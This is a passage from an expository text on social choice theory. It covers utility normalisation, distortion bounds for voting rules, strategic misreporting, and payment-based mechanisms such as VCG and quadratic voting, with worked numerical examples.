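A group can also stop asking whose feelings are stronger and decide how much influence each member should have. Range normalisation rescales each person's utilities so that her worst option gets 0 and her best gets 1:

(u(a) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst))

Applied to the five-person example, it gives these numbers:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons 1, 2 and 3 (each) | 1 | 0.83 | 0 |
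| Persons 4 and 5 (each) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Sum over all five | 3 | 4.5 | 0.8 |

B wins. If the utilities of persons 4 and 5 are divided by ten, the rescaled numbers stay the same, because rescaling removes any difference in units. The group therefore no longer has to find out which version is correct.

If C is removed, persons 1 to 3 give A 1 and B 0, persons 4 and 5 do the opposite, and A wins by 3 to 2. With only two options, range normalisation is equivalent to majority voting, because everyone who isn't indifferent gives one option 1 and the other 0. The order of A and B under range normalisation therefore depends on whether C is available, even though C comes last whenever it is included. Adding up the original utilities puts B ahead of A with or without C.

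Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, accept this violation of Arrow's independence condition as unavoidable. They open by quoting the argument that if comparisons between people rest on preferences alone, evidence of how strongly someone prefers one option to another has to come from how she compares both with other options. Without C, nothing shows that persons 1 to 3 regard A and B as nearly the same. Dhillon and Mertens weaken Arrow's conditions, chiefly by letting the group's ranking respond to strength of preference, and prove that only one rule meets the new conditions. That rule, which they call relative utilitarianism, rescales each person's lottery utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them across people.

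Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler version. They assume that the group's choices between lotteries are consistent and respect unanimous preferences, and ask how the group trades one person's chance of getting her best option instead of her worst against another person's. Three conditions fix the answer:

- **Separability.** The rate of exchange between two people depends only on the preferences of those two. This rules out extra weight for someone because her preferences are unusual in the group.
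- **Invariance.** Suppose everyone regards some options as equivalent to lotteries over the rest. If people change their minds only about which lotteries those options are equivalent to, the rate stays the same. With a rich enough set of possible preferences, this rules out reducing a person's weight because of her tastes.
- **Anonymity.** The group treats all its members alike.

The rate must then be one for one, so raising a person's chance of her best option by one percentage point, at the expense of her worst, is worth the same to the group whoever that person is. The proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, so it doesn't cover a group of five with three options. Börgers and Choo say their conditions describe a planner's choices, and they take no position on whether a planner ought to choose that way.

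Karni and Weymark add a condition of impartiality to Harsanyi's conditions, under which the group should be indifferent between two lotteries if only two people disagree about them and their opposing preferences are equally strong. But they measure strength on the scale from 0 to 1, which treats everyone's full range of preference as equal. They call the choice of scale a normative judgment. Their theorem assumes this judgment, so it can't be used to support it.

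### Giving everyone the same variance

Matching the best and worst options is only one way to equalise influence. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, prefer variance normalisation, which rescales each person's utilities so that everyone's have the same average squared distance from their own mean. Their main subject is how to weigh rival moral theories, but they argue that the mathematics also applies to people. Their aim, which they call equal say, also applies to people, and if anything fits them better, since it is hard to see how one could treat a theory unfairly.

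One of their arguments is geometrical. Treat person 1's utilities as a point with coordinates (6, 5, 0). Someone who is indifferent between all the options lies on the line where the coordinates are equal, and has no effect on the order of the totals. A person's say is then her distance from that line. For person 1, the nearest point on it has her average, 3.67, in every position, and the distance is

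√(2.33² + 1.33² + 3.67²) ≈ 4.5

For persons 4 and 5, this distance is about 7.1. It is proportional to the square root of the variance, so giving everyone equal say means giving everyone the same variance. With a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for each person, the totals are 0.4 for A, 4.1 for B and −4.5 for C, so B still wins.

The conclusion depends on measuring distance along a straight line. If distance is instead the largest gap in any one coordinate, the same argument yields range normalisation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that straight-line distance isn't obviously the correct choice, so they also offer an argument based on voting power. Suppose we know nothing about what the rest of the group wants, and we give one person a tiny amount of extra weight. If her utilities for two options differ by d, the chance that the extra weight changes the result between them is proportional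 to d. When it does, she gains d. Her expected benefit is therefore proportional to d², and averaging d² over all pairs of options gives a multiple of the variance. Someone who cares only about the chance of changing the result would equalise the average of d instead.

Range and variance normalisation can disagree when people spread their utilities differently. Suppose Nora finds five of ten options fully acceptable and rates them 1, and finds the other five unacceptable and rates them 0. Omar rates one option 1, another 0 and the remaining eight 0.5. The group must choose between Omar's favourite, which Nora finds unacceptable, and a middling option that she accepts. Under range normalisation, which uses the 0-to-1 scale, Nora has 1 at stake and Omar 0.5, so the group chooses the middling option. After variance normalisation, Nora has 2 at stake and Omar about 2.2, so the group chooses Omar's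 favourite. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that range normalisation gives too much power to people like Nora, because it ignores everything between the extremes.

Both methods let an option that nobody would choose change the result. If the original example also includes an option D, worth −90 to persons 4 and 5 and 0 to the others, then persons 4 and 5 give A 0.9 and B 1 on the 0-to-1 scale, and A wins by 4.8 to 4.5. A also wins after variance normalisation. Someone who wants A can therefore help it win by proposing an option that the minority dreads. Variance normalisation is also sensitive to copies of existing options. Adding a second C raises the weight of persons 4 and 5, relative to the others, by about a fifth. Copies don't affect range normalisation because they never lie outside the existing range.

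A different statistic would not remove this problem entirely. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about the same research project, says that no rescaling that respects unanimous preferences and avoids a dictator can be independent of irrelevant alternatives or immune to lying. It also says that the project found no clearly best option.

### The utility monster and the person who barely cares

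In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", who gains far more from others' sacrifices than they lose. If such a person joins the original five, with utilities of 1,000 for C and 0 for A and B, the unscaled totals become 18 for A, 35 for B and 1,008 for C. C wins, although the other five all prefer B to C. After range normalisation the totals are 3, 4.5 and 1.8, and B wins.

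Unscaled sums favour the monster, and their defenders accept this. If her loss really is that large, ignoring most of it makes a unit of harm count for less when it happens to her. The same reasoning seems right to most people on a smaller scale, as when a disabled driver gets the parking space by the door because walking is harder for her than for others. The monster is harder to accept partly because nobody has met one, and partly because of Jevons's problem, that a person who claims to feel everything a thousand times as strongly may behave just like everyone else. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that one might think it unfair for her to have so much sway even if the comparison is accurate, and rescale her utilities for that reason.

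Rescaling instead favours people with weak preferences. Suppose the original five are joined by two people who are almost indifferent, with utilities of 0.02 for A and 0 for B and C. The unscaled totals are 18.04 for A and 35 for B. After rescaling, each newcomer gives A a full point, and A wins by 5 to 4.5. Persons 4 and 5 each lose ten points, while the newcomers, who tip the result, gain only 0.02 each. Variance normalisation gives the same winner. Oddly, a newcomer who was exactly indifferent would have no influence, but the slightest preference gives her as much as anyone.

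Karni and Weymark accept this consequence. In their approach, differences in people's capacity for well-being have no ethical significance, so someone who gets little out of life has the same claim on the group as someone who gets a great deal. Supporters of equal votes cannot consistently object, because a vote also counts in full however little the voter cares.

Much of the problem goes away if the group sets each person's scale over all the decisions it might face, instead of resetting it for each menu. Suppose everyone's utilities run from 0 to 10 over that larger set. Dividing them all by ten gives A 1.804 and B 3.5, so the newcomers have little influence here and more on decisions they care about. Removing C from the menu no longer changes the scale either. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also prefer this version because rescaling for each pair is majority voting, which can produce majority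 cycles. They admit that the broader scale is much harder to apply, because it requires knowing roughly where an option falls among everything the group might choose. It also still gives full influence to a person who barely cares about anything.

Researchers who study voting rules can avoid some of these difficulties by assuming a set of utilities and checking how often each rule picks the option with the highest total. Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, argues that this is legitimate even if nobody can measure the utilities reliably, because the same comparison between people applies to every rule and so favours none of them. But how well a rule does can still depend on the comparison, since majority voting picks the option with the highest total in only one of the two versions of the five-person example.

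## How much is lost when votes are counted without regard to strength?

In the original five-person example, majority voting chooses A, whose social utility is 18, over B, whose social utility is 35, about 1.9 times as high. If persons 4 and 5 care only a tenth as much, majority voting loses nothing. We can't tell from the votes which case is real, but we can ask how large the loss could be.

Distortion measures how badly a voting rule can do in the worst case. For a given set of votes and utilities that fit those votes, we can divide the highest social utility of any option by the social utility of the option the rule selects. The rule's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take across all such votes and utilities. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always selects the best option, and a distortion of 10 means that it may select an option with only a tenth of the best option's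 social utility. The computer scientists Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the measure in 2006, and *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) surveys the research that followed.

A ratio of total utilities is meaningful only if utility has a meaningful zero as well as a common unit. If everyone's utility for every option rises by 10, the strength of each preference stays the same, but the totals become 68 for A and 85 for B, and the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.25.

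Without any assumption about utilities, the loss has no limit. Persons 4 and 5 might care a million times as much as the others, and only about B, or persons 1 to 3 might care a million times as much, and only about A. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) note in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* that without such an assumption, only a rule that uses chance can have bounded distortion. Researchers therefore restrict the utilities, and their results depend heavily on which restrictions they choose.

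### When each person's utilities add up to one

The most common restriction is that each person's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1. Like range normalisation, this fixes each person's influence by assumption. Person 1's utilities of 6, 5 and 0 become 0.55, 0.45 and 0, and person 4's utilities of 0, 10 and 4 become 0, 0.71 and 0.29. The totals are 1.64 for A and 2.79 for B, so choosing A now loses a factor of 1.7.

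For the votes in this example, the worst cases are:

| Option chosen | Worst case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A | Persons 1 to 3 are almost indifferent, and persons 4 and 5 care only about B | 3 / 1 = 3 |
| B | Persons 1 to 3 care only about A, and persons 4 and 5 are almost indifferent | 3.67 / 0.67 = 5.5 |

Someone who knows only the votes and wants to limit the worst ratio should choose A, although B is better under the original utilities.

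The guarantees weaken quickly as the number of options grows. Under plurality voting with n people and m options, the winner has at least n/m first places. Each of those people values her first choice at 1/m or more, so the winner's social utility is at least n/m². No option's social utility can exceed n, so the distortion is at most m², or 100 for ten options. No deterministic rule can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

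Borda's rule and the rules that always select a Condorcet winner do far worse. Three people and four options are enough to show why:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A | D | B | C |
| Person 2 | B | D | C | A |
| Person 3 | C | D | A | B |

D beats each of the others by 2 to 1 and also wins under Borda's rule, with 6 points to 4 for each rival. But if each person values her favourite at 0.98 and D at 0.02, D's social utility is 0.06 and A's is 0.98, about 16 times as much. If they value D at 0.002, the ratio is about 166, and it grows without limit as D's value approaches zero.

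The same votes also fit utilities that make D an excellent compromise. If each person values their favourite and D at 0.5 each, D has a total utility of 1.5 and A has 0.5. If person 1 is instead almost indifferent between all four options, D's total is about 1.25 and A's is about 0.25, so choosing A gives about a fifth of the utility that D would.

Kahng, Latifian and Shah, in *Voting with Intensive Preferences*, extend this case to m − 1 groups, each with its own favourite and all with the same second choice. If a rule selects the shared second choice, the loss can be unlimited. If it selects one group's favourite, the loss can be of order m², because the few supporters of that favourite may value it at only 1/m each while nearly everyone else values the second choice at 1/2.

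In these results, plurality voting has a better guarantee than every rule that favors compromises, even though it ignores everything below first place and invites vote splitting. Choosing an option at random, without looking at the votes, has an even better guarantee. Each person gets 1/m on average, and no option could have given them more than 1, so the distortion is at most m. Few people would conclude that a group choosing among ten options should ignore its votes, so a good worst-case guarantee alone is a weak reason to use a rule.

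Rules that use chance as well as the votes do better still. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian and colleagues, 2022) puts their best possible distortion between half of √m and twice √m, where m is the number of options. For 100 options, that is between 5 and 20. For two options, the best possible distortion is 3/2.

Bounds that grow with m are of little use when there are too many options to list, such as all the answers a chatbot could give. Ge and colleagues assume that each option has d features and that a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. With suitable normalisation, the best distortion for rules that use chance is of order √d regardless of the number of options, and adding copies of an option doesn't affect it. The results also change when voters waver. According to *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026), Borda's and Copeland's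 rules have identical distortion bounds under the logistic curve described earlier.

### When utilities come from distances

The guarantees are much better if we instead assume that people and options are points on a map or in a space of political positions. A person's dissatisfaction with an option is her distance from it, so she ranks nearer options higher. The best option for the group is the one with the smallest total distance from everyone. Distortion is then the total distance for the chosen option divided by that smallest total.

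*Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) illustrates the limits of equal votes with two people who disagree about two options, A and B, that are two kilometres apart. If person 1 is at A and person 2 is halfway between the options, just preferring B, their total distance is 1 kilometre to A and 3 to B. If person 2 is at B and person 1 is halfway, just preferring A, the totals are reversed. The votes are the same in both cases, so any rule that doesn't use chance will choose the option with three times the total distance in one of them. A coin toss gives an expected total of 2 kilometres in both cases, twice that of the better option.

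Distances prevent larger losses when a majority decides. Suppose a share s of people prefer A to B, and the two options are a distance L apart. Everyone who prefers A is at least L/2 from B, so B's average cost is at least sL/2. Choosing A over B costs A's supporters nothing extra, and costs each of the others at most L extra, because that is the distance between the options. The average cost therefore rises by at most (1 − s)L. Comparing the two quantities gives

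cost of A / cost of B ≤ 2/s − 1

The limit is 3 for a tie, 2.33 for a majority of 60 percent and 1.22 for a majority of 90 percent. A Condorcet winner has at least half the votes against every rival, so it is never more than three times as bad as the best option.

The five-person example can be expressed as distances. Persons 4 and 5 are at B, ten units from A, and persons 1 to 3 are each 4.5 units from A and 5.5 from B. The strengths of preference are again 1, 1, 1, −10 and −10. The total distance is 33.5 to A and 16.5 to B, a ratio of 2.03, which is within the limit of 2.33.

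When there is no Condorcet winner, Copeland's rule has a distortion of 5. Its winner beats each rival either directly or by beating another option that beats the rival, and an indirect win gives a weaker guarantee. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020), in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*, achieved the best possible distortion, 3, with a rule called Plurality Matching. The rule selects an option for which each person can be paired with a first choice that they like no better than the winner, with each person's first choice used once. The paper proves that such an option always exists.

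A later rule, Plurality Veto, is a simpler way to find one. Each option starts with one point for each person who ranks it first. The people then take turns removing a point from the option they like least among those with points left, and the last option with points wins. In the five-person example, A starts with 3 points and B with 2. Only persons 4 and 5 remove points from A while B has any left, and they can remove only two, so A wins.

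The table compares the two assumptions, using results from Anshelevich and colleagues, from Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah (2023), in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds*, and from *On the Distortion Value of the Elections with Abstention* (2018):

| Rule | Utilities sum to one | Distances |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Order m² | 2m − 1 |
| Borda | No limit | 2m − 1 |
| Copeland | No limit | 5 |
| Plurality Matching | Grows with the number of people | 3 |

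Part of the contrast comes from measuring costs instead of benefits. If we replace each utility u with a cost of 1 − u in the three-person case, where D could be worth next to nothing, D costs 2.94 in total and A costs 2.02. The loss from choosing D is then a factor of about 1.5 instead of 16, although nobody's strength of preference has changed.

The other part comes from the distance assumption, which limits how strongly anyone can prefer one option to another. The limit is the distance between the two options, which is the same for everyone, so nobody can care a thousand times as much as someone with the same position. Kizilkaya, Aggarwal and Micha (2026), in *Metric Distortion of Social Welfare Functions*, show that the loss is unbounded without this restriction. In their example, one person is at A and another at B, and one of them cares x times as much as the other about which option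 comes first. Whichever option a rule puts first, the person at the other option might be the one who cares more, so the loss can keep growing with x.

When a group needs a full ranking and each position counts for some known amount, it can use a suitable version of Plurality Veto to fill first place, then second place and so on, and the distortion is still 3.

A person's burden may also grow faster than distance, as when a journey twice as long is more than twice as tiring. With squared distances, the totals in the two-kilometre example are 1 and 5, so the unavoidable loss rises from 3 to 5. Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah add that people may choose a facility because it is on their way to work, or a candidate because their friends support her. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, reply that a rule with low distortion must do well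 for every arrangement of points that fits the votes, so nobody has to believe in a particular map. The guarantee therefore holds even if we are wrong about where people stand, but it does not cover unequal stakes that no map can represent.

The guarantee also depends on how much of each ballot the rule sees. Plurality Matching needs full rankings. For rules that see only the pairwise shares and don't use chance, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, prove that the best distortion lies between 3.18 and 3.83:

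| What the rule sees | Best distortion without chance | Best distortion with chance |
|---|---|---|
| Only who wins each pairwise vote | At most 5 | 4 |
| All pairwise shares | 3.18 to 3.83 | 3 |
| Full rankings | 3 | 2.113 to 2.125 |

So reducing rankings to pairwise shares has a small cost of its own, before anyone asks about strength.

### What a little information about strength buys

Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu (2019), in *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice*, keep the distance assumption and add one yes-or-no question. Besides saying which of two options she prefers, each person indicates whether the other option is at least τ times as far from her. With two options, the best possible distortion is the larger of (τ + 2)/τ and (3τ − 1)/(τ + 1):

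| Threshold τ | Distortion |
|---|---|
| No question | 3 |
| 1.5 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 2.41 | 1.83 |
| 5 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 2.64 |
| Exact ratios instead of a threshold | 1.41 |

A low threshold doesn't separate strong preferences from very strong ones, and a high threshold groups fairly strong preferences with trivial ones. The best threshold is 1 + √2, or about 2.41. With a threshold of 2, a rule can ignore everyone whose preference is weaker than that and still have a distortion of 2. Knowing only which option people with strong preferences prefer can therefore be more useful than knowing which option each person prefers.

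Even exact ratios leave a possible loss of a factor of √2, or about 1.41, because they don't compare one person's distances with another's. Suppose A and B are 10 kilometres apart. Person 1 is 2.41 times as far from B as from A, and person 2 is 2.41 times as far from A as from B. Person 1 may live between the two, 2.9 kilometres from A and 7.1 from B, while person 2 lives beyond B, 7.1 kilometres from B and 17.1 from A. The distances total 20 kilometres for A and 14.1 for B. The mirror image fits the same ratios and makes A better by the same factor.

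With three or more options, Abramowitz and colleagues obtained a distortion bound of 3.35 using only whether each voter's preference strength passed a threshold, and a bound of 2 using the exact strength ratios. The threshold result improved on the rules known in 2019, but Plurality Matching now does better using rankings alone.

A ballot can also let people mark large gaps in their rankings. Kahng and colleagues give the example of a vegetarian who ranks four restaurants and marks a large gap after the second, because the other two have little she can eat. In their model, a mark means that the next option is worth at most a fraction α of the one above it.

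Such marks can settle the three-person case. Suppose each person marks the gap between her favourite and D to show that D is worth at most a tenth as much to her. If each person's utilities sum to 1, A must be worth at least 0.77 to person 1, while D can be worth at most 0.27 to all three together. A must therefore be worth more in total than D, even though D wins every pairwise vote.

If marking is voluntary, the overall worst case doesn't improve, because voters might not mark anything. Kahng and colleagues therefore define the price of ignorance, which compares the worst case under a rule that ignores the marks with the worst case under the best choice made using them, for the same marked ballots. For randomized rules, the price of ignorance can be of order √m.

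The proof divides people into √m equal groups with different favourites, where m is the number of options, and only one group marks the gaps between options. If a mark means "at most half as good", the best option is at most 4 times as good as that group's favourite. Without the marks, a rule may choose an option that is worse than the best by a factor of at least √m/2. With 10,000 options that factor is 50, compared with 4 when the marks are used. With 100 options it is only 5, so the proof establishes only a modest loss for an ordinary election. For rules that don't use chance, the factor can be at least of order m.

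*Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) studies the same ballot with distances. Voluntary marks again leave the best distortion at 3. If everyone must mark every gap above a fixed size, an unmarked gap is informative too, and a rule can sometimes do better than 3. But the paper's lower bound implies that with ten options, no choice of size brings the distortion below about 2.4. The loss from ignoring voluntary marks is larger than these figures might suggest. It is at least 2.8 with ten options and marks that mean "at least twice as far".

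Amanatidis and colleagues, in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019), start with full rankings and then ask each person for her utility for a few options. One question per person reduces the distortion from order m² to order m. Each person reports her utility for her favourite option, and the option whose supporters' reports have the largest sum wins. No option can be worth more to the group than all the reports combined. That total is divided among at most m options, so the winner is worth at least 1/m of it, and the distortion is at most m.

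In the five-person example, persons 1 to 3 each report 6 for A, and persons 4 and 5 each report 10 for B, so B wins 20 to 18. If persons 4 and 5 cared a tenth as much, they would each report 1, and A would win 18 to 2. Asking one question identifies the better option in both cases.

Shah reports that he and Soroush Ebadian recently showed that asking each person two questions reduces the distortion to order √m, and asking three reduces it to order ∛m. Amanatidis and colleagues keep it below a constant, however many options there are, with a number of questions that grows as the square of the logarithm of m. These results don't require each person's utilities to sum to 1, but they do require honest answers on a common scale. Much of the improvement therefore comes from assuming that strengths of preference can be compared between people, which the votes alone didn't allow.

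### Average cases

A worst case may almost never happen, but calculating an average loss requires an assumption about how utilities arise. Suppose each person's utility for each option is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With three options, a person's first choice is then worth 0.75 on average, the second 0.5 and the last 0.25. Given the rankings in the five-person example, the expected totals are 2.75 for A, 3 for B and 1.75 for C. B is now a better choice than A, even though its worst-case loss was higher. Choosing A gives up about 8 percent on average, compared with a factor of 3 in its worst case.

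The average utilities fall in equal steps from one rank to the next, and so do Borda's points. Borda's rule therefore selects the option with the highest expected total utility. *Optimal Voting* (2026) reports more generally that, when utilities are independent draws from one distribution, the best rule gives each rank points according to its average utility.

Other distributions call for different points. If a person likes a few options a lot and most only a little, as with an exponential distribution, the gap between first and second place is on average twice the gap between second and third. A and B then tie, and a more lopsided distribution favours A.

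For utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, one can also calculate how much of the possible gain a rule captures in a large group. The baseline is an option drawn at random, and 100 percent means always finding the highest total. Borda's rule captures √(m/(m + 1)) of the gain, and plurality voting captures √(3m)/(m + 1):

| Options | Borda | Plurality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 82% |
| 3 | 87% | 75% |
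| 5 | 91% | 65% |
| 10 | 95% | 50% |

With two options, both rules are majority voting, and the missing 18 percent is lost by ignoring strength. But the totals differ very little. With 10,000 people and five options, the expected total is about 5,034 for the best option, 5,031 for Borda's choice, 5,022 for plurality's and 5,000 for a random one. They are this close because independent draws from a single distribution make all the options about equally good.

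When a model places people and options in space, some options can be clearly better than others. *Optimal Voting* cites experiments of this kind in which Borda's rule typically produced much higher social utility than other rules. Yet in the worst case with distances, Borda's rule does far worse than Copeland's, which is another sign that a worst case may reveal little about typical results.

Majority voting and social utility agree on two options when the median and average strength of preference have the same sign. Pivato points out that the signs must match whenever the average is larger in absolute value than the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's strengths vary. In the five-person example, the average is −3.4 and the standard deviation is 5.4, so this guarantee doesn't apply.

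Pivato then assumes that people's utilities are independent draws from a normal distribution in which no two options have the same average. The median and average of a normal distribution are equal, so as the group grows, the Condorcet winner becomes almost certain to have the highest total utility. In his example from a wider class of distributions, with seven options and 10,000 people, the chance of this is at least 97.5 percent. The result also holds in a spatial model where people's ideal positions follow a normal distribution and an option's utility to each person is minus its squared distance from that person's ideal position. The option nearest the centre then usually wins every majority vote and has the highest total utility.

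These models leave out the case that worried Dahl, where the smaller side systematically has more to lose. Suppose that in a large population 60 percent would gain 1 point from choosing A over B and 40 percent would lose 10. In a random group of five, the majority favours A about 68 percent of the time. In a random group of 10,000, the majority practically always favours A, and people lose an average of about 3.4 points each when A is chosen.

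## Will people report honestly how strongly they feel?

If a rule adds up strengths of preference, people have to report them, and someone who knows how the group will use her report has a reason to exaggerate. In score voting, each voter gives every option a number from 0 to 10, and the option with the highest total wins. The utilities in the original five-person example fit this scale. If the group is choosing only between A and B and everyone scores honestly, persons 1 to 3 each give A 6 and B 5, persons 4 and 5 each give A 0 and B 10, and B wins by 35 to 18.

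Only the gap between person 1's two scores affects the result. Her honest scores put A one point ahead, and scores of 10 and 0 would put it ten points ahead. Widening the gap to ten can never make B win, and it makes A win whenever the other voters leave B ahead by more than one point and less than ten. Exaggerating can therefore help her but never hurt her, and the same is true for every voter with a preference, however weak. If two of persons 1 to 3 exaggerate, A wins by 26 to 25. If all three do, A wins by 30 to 20, which is the majority vote of 3 to 2 multiplied by ten.

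Rescaling everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1 (range normalisation) doesn't stop people from gaining by exaggerating. With C as an option, it gave B 4.5 and A 3, but if two of persons 1 to 3 claim that B is as bad as C, B drops to 2.83 and A wins.

A third option also makes it harder to know how to exaggerate. Person 1 should give A 10 and C 0. If she expects a close race between A and B, she should give B 0 as well, but if she fears that C might beat B, she should give B 10. Her score for B then depends more on her forecast than on how much she likes B.

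### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a better result by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others do. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem about rules that take a ranking from each voter and pick one winner without using chance. If at least three options can win under such a rule, it is strategyproof only if one particular voter always gets her favourite among those options.

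Under Borda's rule, B wins the five-person example with 7 points to A's 6. If person 1 moves B from second place to last, B loses a point and ties with A. Her favourite, A, then wins if the group breaks ties alphabetically.

The theorem is about rankings, but Gibbard also proved a more general result that covers scores and anything else people might write on their ballots. If a procedure doesn't use chance, has three or more possible outcomes and has no dictator, someone's best ballot will sometimes depend on how the others vote, as person 1's score for B does. With only two options, score voting gives every voter a ballot that is always best. But that ballot is 10 for the option they prefer and 0 for the other, whether they barely care or care enormously, so the group learns nothing about strength.

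The theorem doesn't show that voters will lie, that they know enough to lie successfully, or that the result would be worse if they did. It also assumes that voters' preferences can take any form. If preferences fit a left–right line, which also rules out majority cycles, a group can choose the median voter's favourite without giving anyone a reason to lie. Following one ballot drawn at random is also strategyproof, because the voter whose ballot is drawn gets what she asked for.

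### Using strength without payments

A group can replace strategyproofness with the weaker requirement that honesty be each person's best choice on average, given what she expects the others to report. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (Azrieli, Jain and Kim, 2025) studies this requirement for groups that must accept or reject a reform, treat all members alike and make no payments.

Even this requirement leaves little room for weighting votes by strength. Everyone who favours the reform, mildly or passionately, wants it to be as likely as possible. If one favourable report made the reform more likely on average than another, every supporter would submit that report. So all favourable reports must have the same average effect, and so must all unfavourable ones.

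If the members' stakes are independent draws from the same distribution, nothing distinguishes the members in advance, and Azrieli and colleagues show that the best rule just counts supporters. The reform should pass if their share exceeds L/(G + L), where G is a supporter's average gain and L is an opponent's average loss. When G and L are equal, this is majority rule. If supporters gain 1 on average and opponents lose 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent, so a group of five should require unanimity. The threshold already reflects how strongly people typically feel, so nobody has to report how strongly they feel. With only two members, a rule that ignores strength is always among the best, even if the members differ.

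When a group has three or more members who differ, reported strength can help. Suppose Ines and Jon are each equally likely to gain 10 or lose 100 from a reform, while Kay is equally likely to gain or lose 1. The rule may not mention anyone by name. If it only counts supporters, it should require unanimity, because a lone opponent may well be someone who would lose 100. The reform then passes one time in eight and yields a total of 21 when it does, so the average gain is 21/8, or about 2.6.

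A better rule also passes the reform when the three reports are 10, 10 and −1. This happens one time in eight and adds 19/8, which brings the average to 5. But Kay could now block the reform by reporting −100 whenever she opposes it. To deter her, the rule also passes the reform when all three report −100. Her lie then stops the reform when Ines and Jon both want it and causes it when they both dread it. Since these cases are equally likely, she gains nothing. (A similar provision covers reports of 1, 1 and −100.)

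The group would also average 5 by letting Ines and Jon decide together and ignoring Kay. The reports help because they show who usually has a lot at stake, which an anonymous rule can't otherwise take into account. But a real group seems unlikely to adopt a rule that approves a reform when every member reports that it would be a disaster. The rule also works only if everyone knows how likely each person's gains and losses are. Azrieli and colleagues note that requiring full strategyproofness would rule out any use of strength here.

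### Payments equal to the harm done to others

People are tempted to exaggerate how strongly they feel because they pay nothing for doing so. In the 1960s and 1970s, the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed a way to charge for it, now called the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. Each person reports how much money her preferred option is worth to her, and the option with the larger total wins. Anyone whose report changes the result pays the amount the others lose from the change.

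Nobody can do better by misreporting how strongly they feel. Suppose A is worth $1 to each of three people and B is worth $10 to a fourth. B wins $10 to $3. Without the fourth person, A would have won by $3, so she pays $3 and comes out $7 ahead. If B were worth only $2 to her, she could still win by reporting $10, but she would pay $3 for something worth $2. If one of A's supporters reports $9 instead of $1, A wins $11 to $10. Without that supporter, B would have won by $8, so she pays $8 for something worth $1 to her.

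The mechanism assumes that money measures everyone's strength of preference on the same scale. If the fourth person is rich and hardly notices $10, B may win even though the others care more. The group also can't simply divide the payments among its members, because a supporter of A who expects to lose could then overstate her preference to increase the payment.

Collusion is a bigger problem. If two of A's supporters both report $20, A wins by $41 to $10. Neither pays anything, because A would still win by $21 to $10 without her report.

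### Quadratic voting

In quadratic voting, people buy votes, and v votes cost v² dollars. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9, so each additional vote costs $2 more than the one before it.

Imagine that each extra vote has a one in ten chance of changing the result. A person who values her preferred result at $60 expects to gain $6 from each vote, so she buys three and stops before the $7 vote. A person who values it at $20 expects to gain $2 from each vote and buys one. The first person cares three times as much and casts three times as many votes. In general, if votes are divisible, the marginal cost at v votes is 2v. Someone with strength of preference u and a chance p of changing the result with each vote stops when

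2v = pu, so v = pu/2

Votes are then proportional to strength, so adding up votes amounts to adding up strengths. A flat price wouldn't have this effect. At $3 a vote, the first person would keep buying as long as she had money and another vote was still likely enough to change the result, while the second would buy none.

This calculation assumes that everyone sees the same chance of changing the result. Someone who overestimates it buys too many votes. The calculation also assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone. If a dollar matters a tenth as much to one voter as to another who feels just as strongly, the first buys ten times as many votes. *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) describes returning the money to everyone in equal shares as one use of it, but that doesn't undo the advantage.

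The usual way to remove the effect of wealth is to give everyone the same number of free credits, although *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) notes that a company could also distribute them in proportion to shareholdings. Free credits have no value outside the vote, so a person who uses them on one issue gives up only influence over the others. If there is only one issue, she gives up nothing, so everyone with 100 credits buys ten votes and the result is majority voting again.

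With several issues, credits show how strongly a person feels about one issue compared with another. Suppose everyone has 100 credits to spend on two issues, and votes are equally likely to matter on both. Someone whose strengths of preference are 3 and 4 casts 6 and 8 votes, using 36 + 64 = 100 credits. Someone with strengths of 30 and 40 casts the same votes. Equal budgets therefore give everyone the same overall weight, much as variance normalisation does, and people can't show that they have more at stake than others.

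The rising price of votes also rewards people who cooperate. Nine votes cost one person 81 credits, but nine people can cast one each for a total of 9, so a voter with eight friends or eight fake accounts can get the same nine votes for far fewer credits. Two people who care about different issues can also gain by trading votes. If each spends 100 credits on their own issue, each issue gets ten votes. If both instead split their credits equally between the two issues, each issue gets 14.

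Secret ballots make it harder to check whether someone has kept such a bargain, but they can conflict with demands for openness. Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used anonymous quadratic voting with equal credits to prioritise spending bills. According to *Quadratic Voting*, a page by Gitcoin, which promotes the method, a court ruled in January 2024 that the anonymity violated the state's open meetings laws.

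### Storable votes

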